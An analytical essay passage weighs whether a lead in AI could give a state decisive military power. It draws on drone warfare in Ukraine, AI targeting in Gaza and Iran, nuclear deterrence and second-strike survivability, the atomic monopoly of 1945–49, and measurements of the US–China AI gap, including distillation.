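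Davis adds an important qualification. Lanchester assumed a steady stream of fire, but drones and missiles arrive in bursts, and a defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, devised a separate formula for this kind of fighting:

ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose 40 missiles are on target, the defenders intercept 30, and it takes two hits to disable a ship. The defenders lose five ships. If 60 missiles are on target, the defenders lose 15 ships, so 50% more missiles disable three times as many ships. If better software lets the defenders intercept 40 missiles, the original attack disables none. When two sides are close to the point at which defences fail, a modest improvement in AI could therefore matter far more than Lanchester's laws suggest.

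Davis concludes that troops must now stay scattered until the last moment, gather quickly to take an objective, and scatter again. That is close to Biddle's advice, although Davis criticises Biddle for playing down the change.

### The war in Ukraine

In the summer of 2023 Biddle applied his theory to Ukraine in a Foreign Affairs essay, "Back in the Trenches", and gave a shorter version in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). He wrote that the tools in Ukraine were often new but had mostly produced results seen in earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. In 1943 alone, Germany lost 113% as many tanks as it had owned on 1 January, and hardly anyone concluded that the tank was obsolete.

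Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find its targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. Artillery caused about three per hundred in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle saw this as continuing a slow trend. Both sides had adapted, partly by jamming the satellite signals that guide rockets but mostly by spreading out and hiding. The figure of eight is shaky because it relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russian casualties and on the assumption that artillery caused 85% of them.

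That assumption soon went out of date. According to *Drone Wars*, from a British politician's newsletter, The Reset, artillery caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023, and drones caused 70 to 80% eighteen months later. By April 2026, Ukraine's drone units caused over 80% of casualties with only a fifth of its troops, according to *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* by Andriy Zagorodnyuk (2026), who was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020. Nobody can check such figures independently, but they all show drones causing a growing share of casualties.

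The evidence on armoured vehicles is less clear. *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2025) reports that FPV drones destroyed only 10 to 15% of vehicles, and mostly hit those that mines or missiles had already stopped. Davis reports that these drones accounted for half of Russia's losses of the T-90, one of its best tanks. The figures cover different vehicles and probably different periods, and tallies can differ on whether to count a stranded tank that a drone finishes off as a drone kill.

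New weapons in Ukraine lose their advantage quickly. Davis says that each side has often countered the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks. In *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, from the American think tank CSIS, Nick Reynolds of RUSI puts the learning cycle at six weeks. Ukrainian engineers, for example, countered Russian jamming with target-locking software. The Bumblebee, a drone funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, carries such software and had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025. Russian technicians who took captured Bumblebees apart praised the quality of the components.

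But both armies also found a way to avoid jamming without AI. They connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. CSIS says the cable limits the drone to about 10 kilometres. AI guidance has no such limit, so it keeps some advantage. The Russians also started moving supplies by donkey, because drones had become so good at finding trucks.

All this innovation has moved the front very little. When the war entered its fifth year in February 2026, neither side had broken through the other's defences and kept advancing. Zagorodnyuk writes that fully autonomous weapons are still immature and often disappoint in battle, and that humans still supply much of the intelligence behind the drones. The war in Ukraine has therefore tested cheap drones thoroughly but AI only in part.

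The technology has still made a difference. Ukraine has held off Russia's much larger army for more than four years, and preventing a defeat is a strategic result even if little territory changes hands. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, describes uncrewed systems as an important source of Ukraine's edge over Russian forces.

### What Russia managed with worse technology

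Russia is well behind the United States in AI and cannot legally buy the best chips. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, that this has hurt Russia less than Americans expect. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Each one costs $30,000 to $35,000 and carries smuggled Western parts, including small Nvidia computers for finding targets. Analysts using public evidence had counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, often on guns and air-defence launchers worth millions of dollars.

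Ruzic thinks the sanctions pushed Russia into good habits. Its engineers test new versions in combat, hear directly from the soldiers who use them, and can change the design within weeks, whereas a Western weapons programme typically takes five to ten years. He believes the United States could adopt some of these habits without first suffering the same shortages.

The evidence for Ruzic's larger claim is weaker than the example. The 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet is Russia's own figure, and Ruzic concedes that secrecy makes failures hard to count. The cost argument holds even if the true rate is much lower. Each hit costs about $42,000 at the claimed rate and would cost about $130,000 if only one Lancet in four hit its target, which is still very little for a launcher worth millions. However, Russia's quicker adaptation has not won it the war.

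His study does support Scharre's view that getting AI to soldiers matters more than having the best model. A country with second-rate AI, smuggled chips and a cheap airframe has kept pace with an opponent backed by Western money, software and engineers.

### Is this a revolution in military affairs?

Strategists call a change in technology a "revolution in military affairs" when, together with new methods and new kinds of organisation, it transforms how armies fight. Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, cites the strategist Andrew Krepinevich's count of only ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century.

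Zagorodnyuk believes that another has begun. He judges this by whether the old methods still work, and he argues that several no longer do. Accurate weapons used to be scarce and expensive, but now both armies use them by the million. Troops who gather for a large attack often take heavy losses before they meet the enemy's ground forces. An air force that controls the sky at high altitude may still be unable to stop drones flying just above the trees. He thinks these changes favour the defender for now.

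*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from CNAS, the American think tank where Scharre works, had reached the opposite conclusion. It found that people still piloted most of the drones, that few drones shared a common network, and that small warheads could not match an artillery barrage. It also found that each side copied the other so fast that neither gained a decisive edge. The comparison with artillery looks dated now that drones cause most of the casualties, but the finding about copying has held up well.

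Antonio Salinas and Jason LeVay argued in 2025 that drones were bringing about a military revolution, but they have since become sceptics. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they compare drones to medieval knights. They argue that knights ruled the battlefield because no state in western Europe could train and pay disciplined infantry after the fall of Rome. The knights lost when the Swiss produced good infantry again, using tactics much like those of ancient Macedonia. Salinas and LeVay think drones do so well in Ukraine for a similar reason: Russia failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft in 2022, and the front froze. In their view, a more capable army would control the air, move fast and overrun the drone pilots.

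No army that manoeuvres well has yet tried to beat drones. Salinas and LeVay acknowledge that nobody has seen two large forces with drones meet on the move, before either has dug in. Ukraine could not break through in 2023, and according to Zagorodnyuk, NATO's 2025 exercises revealed a shocking lack of preparation for this kind of war. If nearly every army manoeuvres too poorly to beat drones, it makes little practical difference whether attacks fail because of the drones or because of the armies.

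The dispute matters less to the race argument than it first appears, because a revolution can transform war without giving anyone a lead. The armies of 1914 all had machine guns and modern artillery, and they fought to a stalemate that lasted most of four years. Zagorodnyuk himself says that Ukraine is ahead in some areas and Russia in others.

Biddle accepts that his theory would fail if a technology could reliably find and destroy any target, however well hidden. AI is the most plausible candidate, because it can combine pictures, sounds, heat and radio signals faster than any staff of analysts. Ukraine's Delta system already merges reports from drones, satellites, microphones and soldiers into one shared map, and the time from spotting a target to firing at it can fall to minutes or even seconds. Davis expects what he calls quiet data to limit this ability. Several sensors can detect a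 tank at once, but a single mobile phone is lost among thousands of others in a city. Small groups of Russian infantry still creep forward under constant surveillance. If AI learns to detect them too, dispersal and cover will lose much of their value and the first premise will become far stronger.

### AI targeting in Gaza and the war with Iran

The clearest figures on how AI speeds up targeting come from Gaza. CSIS reports that Israeli officers used to identify about 50 targets a year there by hand, and that a system called Gospel, which sifts phone messages, satellite images and drone video, can produce more than 100 a day, roughly 700 times the earlier rate. Some analysts said they had too little time to check every target carefully, and one admitted to spending just 20 seconds on each. Israel did enormous damage to Hamas, but even with much faster targeting, the fighting went on for two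 years before the ceasefire of October 2025.

Iran was a harder opponent, with a large army and its own weapons industry. The United States had already bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Greenwood credits that raid to three decades of progress in precision weapons. *The Follies of Predicting War* (2026) recounts that the United States and Israel launched massive air strikes on Iran about eight months later. American commanders had the Maven Smart System to help them choose targets. The software's contribution is hard to separate from that of the aircraft, bombs and spies, which were all far better than Iran's to begin with.

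Iran replied with large numbers of Shaheds, cheap long-range drones that crash into their targets. According to Zagorodnyuk, they struck American bases and the infrastructure of American allies across the Middle East, and exposed the limits of even advanced Western air defences. Although the United States had the most advanced AI in the world, some of the remedies came from Ukraine, a much poorer country with more practice against these drones, which it had faced since 2022. American forces studied Ukraine's interceptor drones, jamming and shared warning networks, and in some places used them to protect their own bases.

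The number of targets the strikes hit does not show whether they achieved their political purpose. The June 2025 raid did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, since a second campaign followed. In its report on the 2027 defence bill, the Senate committee still counts Iran among America's adversaries. Bombing has rarely produced quick political results on its own. In 1999, as Greenwood recalls, fourteen NATO countries flew some 40,000 sorties against Serbia over eleven weeks, and Slobodan Milosevic gave way only when he also faced the threat of a ground invasion.

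### How large does the gap have to be?

Some technological advantages have been overwhelming. At Omdurman in Sudan, in September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with Maxim machine guns, modern rifles and artillery faced about 52,000 followers of the Mahdist state, most of whom had spears, swords or old firearms. Roughly 12,000 Mahdists and 48 men on the British side died. By the square law, each soldier in the British force was about 460 times as effective as each opponent. Britain also achieved its political aim, and controlled Sudan until 1956.

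Even there, technology was not the only cause. The Mahdists charged across open ground in daylight, which an army must not do against modern firepower, according to Biddle's theory. Machine guns and bad tactics each made the other deadlier, as tank sights and bad tactics did in Iraq.

Smaller technological advantages were less reliable. In January 1879, at Isandlwana in southern Africa, about 20,000 Zulus, mostly with spears and shields, overran a British camp of about 1,800 people that had modern rifles and two field guns. By the square law, when a force is outnumbered eleven to one, each of its soldiers must be about 120 times as effective as an enemy soldier for it to fight to a draw, and the rifles did not give the British that large an advantage. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia closed the technological gap by buying modern rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and in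 1896 his army of around 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of about 17,000 at Adwa.

A country can also misjudge the technology gap. In an article for the Army War College, the military historian Con Crane (2026) recalls that American commanders expected to be far ahead in Korea, but within a year Soviet MiG fighters forced American bombers to stop flying by day. Even a country with a real lead may not get the result it wants. Greenwood lists North Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan as technologically backward opponents that denied the United States its war aims. The Viet Cong responded to American air power by digging 155 miles of tunnels near Saigon with hand tools.

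No fixed technological lead guarantees a victory like Omdurman rather than a defeat like Isandlwana, because the lead a country needs depends on how badly it is outnumbered, how well the enemy hides and whether it has to win a battle or govern a population. When Amodei compares swordsmen with Marines, he assumes a gap about as large as the one at Omdurman. To create a gap that large, the American lead in AI, which Scharre put at six to twelve months, would have to grow into a much larger lead in weapons. Those weapons would also have to reach the troops before the other side could buy, copy or steal an equivalent. Menelik had years to collect his rifles, but in Ukraine the enemy often counters a new weapon in six to twelve weeks.

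## Could a lead in AI overcome a rival's nuclear weapons?

The main obstacle to dominating China, Russia or North Korea with better AI is that they have nuclear weapons, which the Mahdists at Omdurman and Iraq in 1991 did not. A government that could still destroy an invader's cities after losing every battle is too dangerous to conquer.

A country has what strategists call a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon writes that before 1945, an attacker generally had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its people. Nuclear missiles can destroy them without defeating the army first. Fearon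 compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

North Korea has nuclear weapons but less than half of South Korea's population. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States and South Korea have little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Fearon expects that a nuclear-armed country could also resist a rival with AI-guided drone swarms or an economy transformed by AI.

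Nuclear deterrence has limits. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine and Taiwan are not among them. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit advanced AI in battle might seize territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital. AI could therefore decide a war over Taiwan even if it could never help anyone conquer China or the United States.

To go further, the leader in AI would have to take away its rival's second strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that AI might do this by revealing submarines, pinpointing mobile launchers or making a missile shield work. (They also propose that states deter one another from seeking such power by threatening to sabotage AI projects.)

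### How reliable would the attack have to be?

Suppose that a country is able to retaliate with 100 warheads, and that the attacker has the same chance, *r*, of stopping each one, either before launch or in flight. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

chance that no warhead gets through = *r*¹⁰⁰

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through |
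|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker runs a one in ten risk of losing at least one city. The attacker would also struggle to know that the true figure was 99.9%. Engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, but nobody can rehearse destroying Russia's submarines even once. This is one of Fearon's main reasons for doubting that AI could give a leader enough confidence to strike.

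An attacker can improve its odds by combining a first strike with missile defences. If the strike destroyed 99% of a rival's 600 warheads and the defences stopped 95% of the rest, each of the 600 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through, and the chance that none did would be about 74%. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, relies on this kind of combination in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), arguing that the better a country's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

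The warheads' chances of getting through are not independent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, all of which are lost if it sinks. A cyberattack on the command network could stop every warhead at once. If that attack had an even chance of working, and the attacker otherwise had a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, the chance of no retaliation would rise from 0.6% to just over 50%. The attacker's defences can also fail together, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool every interceptor running the same software.

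People also disagree about whether the attacker needs to stop every weapon. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. If that is right, AI could change who gives way in a crisis well before it allowed an attacker to stop every weapon.

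### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but the ocean is noisy and missile submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

AI could search for faint patterns across sonar recordings, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and satellite radar images of the sea surface, where a moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which he says can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine the satellites find. But Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that only one of the proposed technologies, the use of AI to process sonar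 data, can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

The same sensors can also protect submarines. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home, where their own ships, aircraft and mines can threaten anything that hunts them. Sensors are much easier to install and maintain there than off an enemy's coast. American submarines, which are harder to hear, have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Drones could mislead hunters by imitating the sound of a submarine. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the three countries could move submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

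A temporary advantage is more plausible. For parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But it could never have destroyed them all at once.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI has better prospects here, because satellites and aircraft can see land and probably already collect more data than analysts have time to study. If software can narrow down the area where a truck might be, an attacker needs fewer nuclear warheads to cover that area, even without knowing the truck's exact position. Countermeasures such as netting over roads, dummy trucks, and short moves at night or under cloud are fairly crude, and a country that is behind in AI can still afford them. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts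 Institute of Technology, concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable because the available countermeasures were so cheap.

### Could AI make missile defence work?

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defender has to detect the launch, track warheads moving at up to 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them. AI could help most with the tracking and sorting, but it would need good data on enemy decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

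Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. He expects AI to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. He also considers a case in which interceptors cost $100,000, where the country leading in AI could build them faster than a rival without such AI could build missiles.

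His figures do not quite support this. A tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. At the two rocket companies he examines, the direct costs of what they sell, including materials and production labour, make up 31 to 51% of spending. Even if AI did all the research, design and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. To get a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce the direct costs by roughly 70 to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think these could fall a long way. An instrument that a satellite uses to find its bearings can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes so much design and testing. But the rival can also add decoys, which cost much less than missiles.

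A rival could also get around the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, which Fearon links to Russian worries about American missile defence. He also points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a government facing a perfect shield might use the same routes to hide small nuclear bombs in its enemy's cities. Such bombs would restore deterrence in a particularly frightening way, since nobody could be sure where they were or who controlled them.

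### Attacking warning systems and commanders

A state might try to prevent its rival from ordering a nuclear strike, rather than attack the weapons themselves. AI will probably help with cyberattacks sooner than with finding submarines, because an attacker can copy software but would have to build fleets of sensors to find submarines. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a warning system outright, but thinks it could confuse or delay one.

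Disabling a rival's nuclear command network with a cyberattack would be difficult. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and underground bunkers. Nuclear states keep some equipment disconnected from outside networks, and they could disconnect more. An attacker cannot test its malware on the real target without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake an intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Even if the cyberattack succeeded, the attacker would probably have only a limited time to find and destroy the weapons before the victim repaired its network.

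Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the officers conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Russia has reportedly kept it, and North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

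AI could make such arrangements more capable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The danger is a false alarm like the one in 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was wrong.

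An attacker could also use AI to target the crews and officers, by blackmailing them, forging a commander's voice or persuading them over months that an order to launch would be illegitimate. Authentication codes give some protection against forgery, and a country can require several people to confirm an order. To stop retaliation, the attacker would have to influence enough people on every surviving submarine and in every missile unit, without any of them reporting it. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could reliably control people's minds, but he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

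### Amodei's reply

Amodei is not convinced that these obstacles are enough. He thinks powerful AI might find ways to strike submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

Fearon objects that if we assume an AI may have any power that physics allows, we can always imagine another threat, and no defence is ever good enough. Racing to get such an AI first would not make sense either, he adds, because nobody could trust even their own government with so much power. He prefers to ask what a very intelligent machine still could not do. For example, it could not predict a general's private coin tosses, which the general can use to choose where the missiles go.

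Amodei's second argument is that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Better submarines and decoys would not solve this problem. Unlike an invader, a foreign power that gradually gained control of a country's officials, media and voters might never do anything that justified destroying a city.

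Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. Social media has so far made people more divided and distrustful, and he expects AI to do the same. States also have a poor record of coercing nuclear powers through sanctions, hacking or propaganda. But a takeover might not need a majority. Blackmailing a few dozen ministers and generals, or helping a friendly faction win power, might be enough. Amodei's second argument is therefore the harder one to dismiss, though it also has the least evidence. It applies more to open societies than to China, which censors its internet and watches its officials closely, so it gives democracies more reason to fear a Chinese lead than to expect much from their own.

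The danger to the weapons themselves depends largely on how quickly the threat develops. Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time, and a rival that does not know it is vulnerable will not start on them. Thousands of new interceptors or ocean sensors would be hard to hide, but Winter-Levy points out that better software for analysing pictures a country already collects would not be. He and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect deterrence to survive gradual progress, but they say a jump to superhuman AI within weeks or months could change that. Even then, a president would have to trust the AI's findings. Lalwani imagines an adviser announcing that AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and doubts that the president would risk American cities on that claim.

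Fearon's case weakens the argument for racing, even for people who distrust China. If nuclear weapons would protect China from an American lead in AI, they would also protect the United States from a Chinese one. The United States would then have less reason to accept a serious risk of disaster in order to win the race.

### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it gained less from them than many people expected, partly because it had so few. The stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble a bomb, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

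The atomic bomb gave America little influence over Eastern Europe. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing important. By the end of February 1948 communists controlled Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union had troops in most of these countries, and Stalin doubted that Truman would start an atomic war to remove them.

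In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin gave up. Fear of the bomb did not stop him from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

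Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. Truman's government rejected preventive war. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not believe the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

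They also had military reasons. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

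People who expect more from AI can reply that a lead in AI might become usable power more quickly, because software is much easier to copy than a plutonium bomb. But a country that led in AI today would face rivals that already have atomic weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have during the American monopoly.

The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, had separately given Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the test within days, but some senior American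 officials at first refused to believe that the monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no equivalent way to detect a rival's superintelligent AI, so a country might lose its lead without noticing.

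## How large is the American lead over China, and how long could it last?

The race argument's second premise is that the first country to lead in AI can keep its lead. Outsiders cannot examine unreleased models, but several organisations test the released ones. By late 2026 most of these organisations put the best Chinese models about six or seven months behind the best American ones.

### Measuring the gap

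To measure the gap in months, a tester takes the best Chinese model, finds the first American model that did equally well, and counts the months between their release dates. Deciding what "equally well" means is the hard part, because one model may be better at mathematics and another at programming.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d*, then

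chance that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI puts every model on one scale by finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and found it about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. GPT-5.5 led by only 100% to 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but by 71% to about 32% on hacking problems, which matter more to an army.

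DeepSeek's own choice of tests made its model look only two months behind. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes a similar pattern in an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be teaching to the test, perhaps unintentionally.

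The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Testers disagree about the trend. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed fairly constant. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight (openly released) models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

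*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. That figure is consistent with the others, because gaining a few points on a test can take months.

Release dates probably understate the lead. According to an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before selling them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The analysis suggests adding about two months to the lead to account for this. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could reach nine months as Washington restricts Chinese access to American chips and models. A nine-month lead would still be only a quarter of the three years in Amodei's comparison of swordsmen with Marines.

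### What the advantage in chips is worth

The United States is much further ahead of China in compute than in models, but published figures for its compute advantage vary widely. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, puts it at about 9 to 1. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute in 2025 at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

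These figures count different things at different times. ChinaTalk explains that the 16-to-1 ratio comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and compares the leading AI companies of each country, including the computing power that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack and the Federal Reserve compare whole countries. 80,000 Hours also says that America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but that ratio measures production, and China uses many American chips. Smuggling makes China's total harder to count by any method.

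The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times the compute should give a lead of 13 months. It also thinks that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, wins back about half of that for China, or 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Four times the chips is two doublings and 16 times is four, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

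lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

| Compute ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack, one leading company against another | 6 months |
| 5.3 to 1 | Federal Reserve | 8 months |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack, whole countries | 10 months |
| 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress | 13 months |
| 170 to 1 | Needed for a two-year lead | 24 months |
| 2,200 to 1 | Needed for a three-year lead | 36 months |

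This is a rough rule based on past progress, but it implies that the disagreement between ratios of 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 matters less than it seems, because it changes the estimated lead by less than three months. It also implies that, at the historical rate, no plausible advantage in chips would produce a three-year lead.

Compute is also needed to run models after they are trained. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a country's whole AI industry. China can gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still have too few to run it on a large scale. Parrack calculates that if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers. In a contest between AI hackers, having more of them could matter more than having models that are a few months ahead.

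### How the lead leaks

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who keeps pace with much less effort by riding close behind another. It estimates that without the benefit of following American companies, they would be 13 to 14 months behind them instead of six or seven.

Distillation is probably the largest source of help. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. A competitor can avoid much of that computation by asking the finished model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

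Toner (2026) told the US Senate that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Researchers linked to China's army and defence industry are also studying distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

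The benefit of this copying is uncertain. The estimate of 6.5 months relies on a few published experiments. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that most distillation is routine data processing, and that the campaigns Anthropic described were of very mixed value. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

American developers have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning and to block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that Chinese companies now harvest 90 to 99% less data as a result, but it expects them to find ways around these measures. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Customers of a programming model also need to see the code it writes and the tools it uses, so competitors can copy those even without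 the reasoning. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical barriers alone will probably not stop the copying.

But distillation is a poor way to overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, who founded TikTok's owner, ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap.

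Methods also spread when researchers publish papers and change jobs. A company that knows an approach has worked elsewhere avoids many failed experiments, and by waiting a few months it can buy training data for far less than the leaders paid. But everyone can use a published discovery. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps companies with little compute more than those with a lot. Chinese discoveries, such as DeepSeek's ways of making models cheaper to run, also help American companies.

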